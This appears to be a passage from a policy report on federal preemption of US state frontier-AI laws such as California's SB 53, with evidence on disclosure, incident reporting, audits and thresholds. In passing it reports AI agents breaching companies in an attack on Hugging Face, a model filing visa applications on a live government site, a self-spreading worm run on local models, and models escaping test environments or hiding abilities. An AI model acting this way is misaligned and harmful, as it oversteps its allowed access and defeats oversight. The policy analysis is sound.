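The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system. The center's authorized budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the Justice Department, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

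Bullock found two large gaps in the draft. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an employee who reported a serious but legal danger had no protection. It also did not clearly require developers to fix problems that auditors found.

### Who objected

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that displacing state law would be a "generational mistake". His group had been running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding state law.

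Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She also said it traded away child safety and civil rights laws for nothing. That claim is overstated, because the draft preserved civil rights laws that apply to everyone and included licensed audits with penalties of $1 million a day. Her criticism was stronger for child safety laws that affect how companies train chatbots.

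The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft may therefore have been too strong for the president, who would have to sign it, though many Democrats found it too weak.

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Its preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill would preserve state laws that protect minors.

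| State law | 2025 moratorium (House text) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Blocked | Displaced by similar federal duties | Main target |
| California's training-data law | Blocked | Displaced | Probably survives |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Blocked | Disputed | Probably survives |
| Child safety rules for chatbots | Mostly blocked | At risk if they require retraining | Survive |
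| General consumer and injury law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause would override SB 53. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a court might well decide that its duties are not new. The clause would then leave SB 53 in place but stop California from strengthening it.

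Under the bill, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly compliance audit if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would need licensed auditors to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, which no state has the power to do.

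Some critics of the June draft changed their minds. Nat Purser, who had voiced concerns about the draft, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

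### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). A federal moratorium on state AI laws that offers nothing in return now has almost no chance of passing before 2029.

A federal AI safety law that preempts some state laws is more likely since the 2026 midterm elections. The morning after the elections, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. He expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass in the first months of 2027.

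That forecast seems optimistic because Trump keeps his veto. By Hashim's count, a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill because AI companies have softened their opposition and the defeat could lead him to change advisers.

Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In a November 19 outline, she proposed "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal law did. On December 1, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she also called for evaluators working inside the largest laboratories, reports of near misses, and a federal power to pause models whose developers fail to control catastrophic risk.

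A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is hard to apply when the two rules differ in kind. A state rule requiring incident reports within 72 hours is clearly stricter than a federal rule allowing 15 days. But if a state requires one yearly audit with a published report and the federal rule requires two confidential ones, neither is clearly more protective, and someone has to decide which rule counts as stricter. Federal health privacy rules use a similar test, and hospitals have to compare them with each state's law, often provision by provision.

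### The case for one national rule

When they released their first draft, Obernolte and Trahan gave the simplest argument for a federal law: "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). Someone in Ohio can use a model trained in California to attack a hospital in Maine. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that proponents also argue that consistent standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation. Trahan's staff made a related point about AB 2013, which applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to the largest laboratories.

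The argument about cost is weaker for frontier laws than for other AI laws because the three states' texts are already very similar. Trump's warning that state rules will let China catch up is also weak, because publishing a safety framework takes a frontier developer very little time or money.

Bullock makes a better case, based on what governments are able to do. He argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, only the federal government will have the staff, money and legal powers to deal with it. It cannot build that capacity in a few weeks, so it should start now. Illinois has no explicit power to write rules for its auditors, who depend on the companies that pay them. Bullock fears that companies will therefore choose the least demanding auditors. California cannot make xAI publish more than the cursory framework it has posted. A federal agency could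 set minimum standards for both auditors and frameworks.

He also describes what happens without a statute. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Whether or not the danger was real, officials were improvising with powers designed for other purposes, and the company got no hearing.

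These are strong arguments for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without displacing state laws. An expert federal agency could work alongside SB 53. The main reason to include preemption is to win Republican votes, and Democrats will need fewer of those next year.

The plan also depends on who runs the agency. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little public concern about AI safety. If the department wrote weak standards, a national rule would apply them in every state.

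### The case for state authority

Supporters of state authority point first to Congress's inaction. Carson argues that states have protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Congress has also not passed a law on frontier AI, though three states have.

Bullock, who wants a federal law, accepts much of this. He worries that broad preemption would freeze the rules of 2026 while models became more dangerous, because states have found it much easier to legislate than Congress has. The three-year limit in the June draft was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject. It might not have worked, because Congress could have renewed the preemption without improving the safeguards. Three years is also a long time in AI, since the most capable public models of late 2023 could not do a day's programming work unaided.

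Trahan now calls state laws "a blueprint" for Congress, and the federal bills do copy SB 53's definitions and Illinois's audit. States can also discover mistakes before the whole country makes them. California's narrow list of reportable incidents failed its first serious test in July 2026. If Congress had copied that list a year earlier, the same gap would have existed nationwide.

She also argues that SB 53 has not made California lose its lead in AI. That is true, but the law has been in force for less than a year and requires little of companies, so it is not good evidence about the effects of mandatory testing or shutdown powers.

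The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, proposes a federal minimum that states may exceed, and cites the Clean Air Act as a model. States could still respond quickly, and people would have the federal protections even if their own legislature did nothing.

But it would not produce one national rule. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it would have to follow whichever state had the strictest rule on training. That would often be California, and people elsewhere would live with decisions by legislators they can't vote out. Congress could limit the problem as it did for cars, by letting other states choose only between the federal standard and one alternative, but it would have to decide which state writes that alternative.

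## Evidence on whether state law makes frontier models safer

The dispute over preemption matters for safety only if state laws achieve something that federal law and the companies would not. State law could make frontier models safer by holding developers to published commitments, helping officials learn of dangers they would otherwise miss, making developers pay for harm, or giving Congress a text to copy. Only one of the three frontier laws, California's SB 53, is in force, and by early December 2026 it had been in effect for just 11 months. Researchers have so far measured documents and reports rather than accidents prevented.

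### Publishing and keeping commitments

The best evidence of what developers promised before SB 53 took effect is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A developer that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was in things another company already did.

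Some of the lowest scores were on points that matter for enforcement. No developer reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken its commitment.

These scores measure only what companies wrote, so a developer could raise its score by adding promises it doesn't keep. Scoring the current frameworks on the same 65 criteria would still be the clearest way to see whether they improved after January 2026.

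Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, makes a narrower comparison of revisions before and after January 1, 2026. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. An important change counted as silent unless the company disclosed what kind of commitment had changed, and in which direction, in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Silent changes made up 60% of the important changes in three revisions from before that date and 67% in five later ones.

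These figures are weak evidence that SB 53 failed. The law requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, which might be expected to lower the silent share, but it does not require a list of changes, so a developer can comply and leave many changes unmentioned. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu also relied on Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

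Zhu also recorded whether existing commitments got stronger or weaker. About 78% of the changes before 2026 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. A weaker commitment doesn't always make a model more dangerous, since a company may drop a test that has stopped being informative. But developers were silent about 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind once used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate when AI would be speeding up AI research dangerously. It later replaced this with a vaguer reference to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

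Zhu's figures are also hard to use for judging SB 53 because they mostly describe the developers' older, voluntary policies, and some companies now make their legal commitments in other documents. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with wording close to the act's, and it moved its commitments on security audits there. A company could loosen its voluntary policy while making firm promises in the document that California enforces. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has done this, because it has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework.

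xAI may be the simplest case for California's attorney general to look into. It published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 does not define a material modification.

It is much harder to measure whether developers keep their promises than to measure what they promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says it is uncertain how well these frameworks work. It also says that outside checks on compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized audits exist. The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI are the main exception, but they cover only a few releases by one company. Illinois's audits should provide much better evidence from 2028.

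State law also seems to have had little influence on one of the most cautious release decisions of 2026. In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that another company might have decided differently. At most, SB 53 could have held Anthropic to a promise in the company's own framework.

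### Giving the government information

The Office of Emergency Services' yearly summaries of incident reports start in 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, and should provide the first official count. The attorney general must produce a similar summary of reports from protected employees. Outsiders cannot count either kind of report themselves because SB 53 exempts both from public records requests.

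A low number of incidents will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong or that few of the problems that occurred met the act's narrow definition. Researchers would need to compare the state's total with the incidents that came to light in other ways.

Those other ways have worked better so far. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, found that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. California may have received confidential reports of these incidents, but the state has confirmed that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting duty.

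Kara wants reporting rules to cover near misses and models that are still in training or testing. He would also require developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. He proposes independent investigations of serious incidents, and suggests piloting legal protection for companies that come forward, to encourage early and candid reports.

Developers have also reported incidents directly to the federal government. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website after a practice form failed to load. California's SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model had apparently not deceived its developer, but Anthropic told the federal government anyway. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026)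 describes how the White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and asked a senior defense official to design a reporting process. Federal officials may therefore soon learn of incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover, without any new statute.

Information is useful only if officials can interpret it, and state teams can be tiny, as Colorado's budget for its law on automated decisions shows. California's Office of Emergency Services has hired a co-author of the Carnegie report, but one expert cannot follow every frontier developer.

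California can also draw on outside experts. The Governor lists four advisers on November's recommendations, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Advising on a report does not mean they would be on call when a developer reports that it has lost control of a model. Better measures of capacity would be how many technical staff California has for this work and how long they take to review an incident.

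Mandatory audits would shift some of the work to outside evaluators, but legislators are still learning about their pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Creating liability

SB 53 adds little liability for harm, since it gives injured people no new right to sue. Another California law, AB 316, may matter more to victims. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants from denying responsibility on the grounds that an AI system acted autonomously.

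The best test so far is the state's suit against OpenAI, which relies on older laws, but no court has ruled on its claims. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards in July, four months before the suit, so embarrassment probably explains those changes better than liability does.

Liability can make models safer without a judgment if fear of one leads developers to take more care. That effect should be visible in the premiums insurers charge frontier developers, the safeguards insurers require, and whether developers change their testing after a competitor is sued. A ruling that OpenAI must isolate its experiments would be stronger evidence, especially if other developers then did the same.

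### A template for national law

There is good evidence that federal legislators borrow from the states. In the CSIS report, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta find that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used the same core elements as the state frontier laws. The draft also adopted a model for independent verification bodies that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted.

But Congress has not passed the draft or its successor, so this influence has not yet made any model safer. It is also unclear how much of the template came from the states, and a federal bill written without state laws to copy might have looked similar. Caroli and Mehta trace the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order. They describe state, European and company rules as evolving together, often with the same people involved. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired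 a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report behind SB 53 and was vice-chair of another group on the code.

By the time the template reached Congress, it had also lost its strictest parts, the kill switch requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The laws that passed required roughly what the industry already did, so copying them nationwide would mainly help by binding companies that might otherwise abandon those practices.

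### Disclosure without a safety standard

Critics of SB 53 object that a company can comply with a disclosure law and still release a dangerous model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the act against ten principles on a four-level scale. It gives none the top rating, and rates three as partial, five as vague and two as absent. It concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

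The ratings reflect a view of what the law should contain and do not measure its effects. One of the two missing principles is data stewardship, which California partly covers in a separate law on training data.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom's own view that the law "does a little, not enough".

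Supporters reply that there is not yet an agreed way to tell whether a frontier model is safe. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that disclosure and incident reports can give legislators the information to write better rules later. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds.

That reply is convincing for questions such as how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, but less so for ordinary precautions. A state does not need years of reports to require that a developer keep a hacking test off the open internet.

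Whether state law makes models safer also depends on how informative the reports are. Reason warns that quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, due even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real dangers. Researchers could test this by checking how often a developer's published assessment changes from one model to the next, and whether it mentions problems that outside testers later find.

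### Thresholds that miss dangerous models

SB 53 can fail to cover a dangerous model as well as a dangerous incident. Reason cites evidence that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every 16 months. At that rate, a model trained in September 2028 could match one that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 with a quarter as many, well below the act's threshold. Its developer would have no duties under the act unless it had also trained a model above the threshold.

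The number of models covered today is uncertain. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* states that no existing model met the threshold, though it estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law. CSIS counted three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and a model without an estimate may still exceed the threshold.

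California keeps no register of covered developers. New York's ownership statements, which begin in 2027, should give the first official list. Brookings reports concern that companies will stay just under a threshold to avoid the rules. A cluster of models trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations would suggest this, but outsiders could see it only if developers disclosed how much computation they used.

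One reply is that a developer can't escape the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training, because the act counts every stage. Another is that the state's technology department will review the definitions every year. But only the legislature can change the threshold, and if it does so every few years, the threshold will probably always be somewhat out of date.

### Foreign and open-weight models

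California has unusual reach over AI companies. In his September order, the governor counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. SB 53 also applies to frontier developers elsewhere, but a Chinese company with no American staff or assets could ignore a penalty.

Some foreign models fall outside the act. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American legislators when it was released in January 2025, but the company's published figures imply that R1's base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold.

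Open-weight models are an even harder problem. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer may never learn what happened. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face, and they call for incident reporting that does not depend on frontier developers.

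State law can still help before a covered developer publishes a model's weights. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the release date, while the developer can still reconsider the release. If dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, hospitals and power companies could also learn of them from reports about those models before open models have the same abilities.

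These replies don't help much against someone who already has a capable model on a private computer. A federal disclosure law would have the same weakness, though the federal government can also negotiate with other governments and use export controls. For open models, states may do more good by improving the defenses of hospitals and utilities than by writing rules for developers.

### What compliance costs

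The best-known cost estimates for AI rules concern much broader laws. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the proposed EU AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. It based this figure on a European Commission-funded study of how much compliance would add to the cost of a high-risk system. Researchers who worked on that study objected that the think tank had applied their upper estimate far too widely, because it was meant for companies with no quality controls.

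California's privacy agency estimated the cost of its rules from the number of businesses they would cover and the hours each duty would take. It first expected its rules on automated decisions to cost businesses $834 million in the first year. After it narrowed the rules in 2025, the estimate fell to $143 million, largely because the new version covered far fewer businesses.

Neither estimate is very useful for judging the cost of SB 53, which covers a handful of companies. If one of them hired 20 extra people at $500,000 each, which is probably more than it would need for reports that build on documents it already writes, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. Brookings notes that the law largely turns existing practices into legal duties, so the extra cost to most of these companies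 is probably lower.

Indirect costs are harder to estimate. Brookings suggests that start-ups the law doesn't cover may voluntarily adopt similar practices as customers and investors come to expect them. It reports that some venture capital investors worry about the cost to the companies they fund. Safety staff may also spend time on filings instead of testing, which could make a law counterproductive even if it cost little money. Developers could supply the missing figures by recording the staff hours spent on each legal duty, separately from the safety work they would have done anyway.

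### Who wants the states to do more

Support for stronger state action grew during 2026, including among people who had preferred a light approach. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, now wants mandatory testing and shutdown powers. He has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a minimum standard. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

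Companies' responses have been less uniform. Anthropic backed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked for a stronger act only after the attack on Hugging Face. Brookings reported that Google and OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 but stressed the importance of federal preemption.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step". Caroli and Mehta argue that only a binding regime can guarantee that a developer withholds a dangerous model. Bengio has long argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". Reason prefers to keep the law narrow but warns that legislators may turn to stricter measures if disclosure becomes a formality.

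The case for a stronger law still rests mainly on judgments about where AI is heading, because nobody has measured how much the current law reduces risk. California could make its next law easier to evaluate by finding out how often each developer's models escape their test environments, both before the law takes effect and every year afterward.
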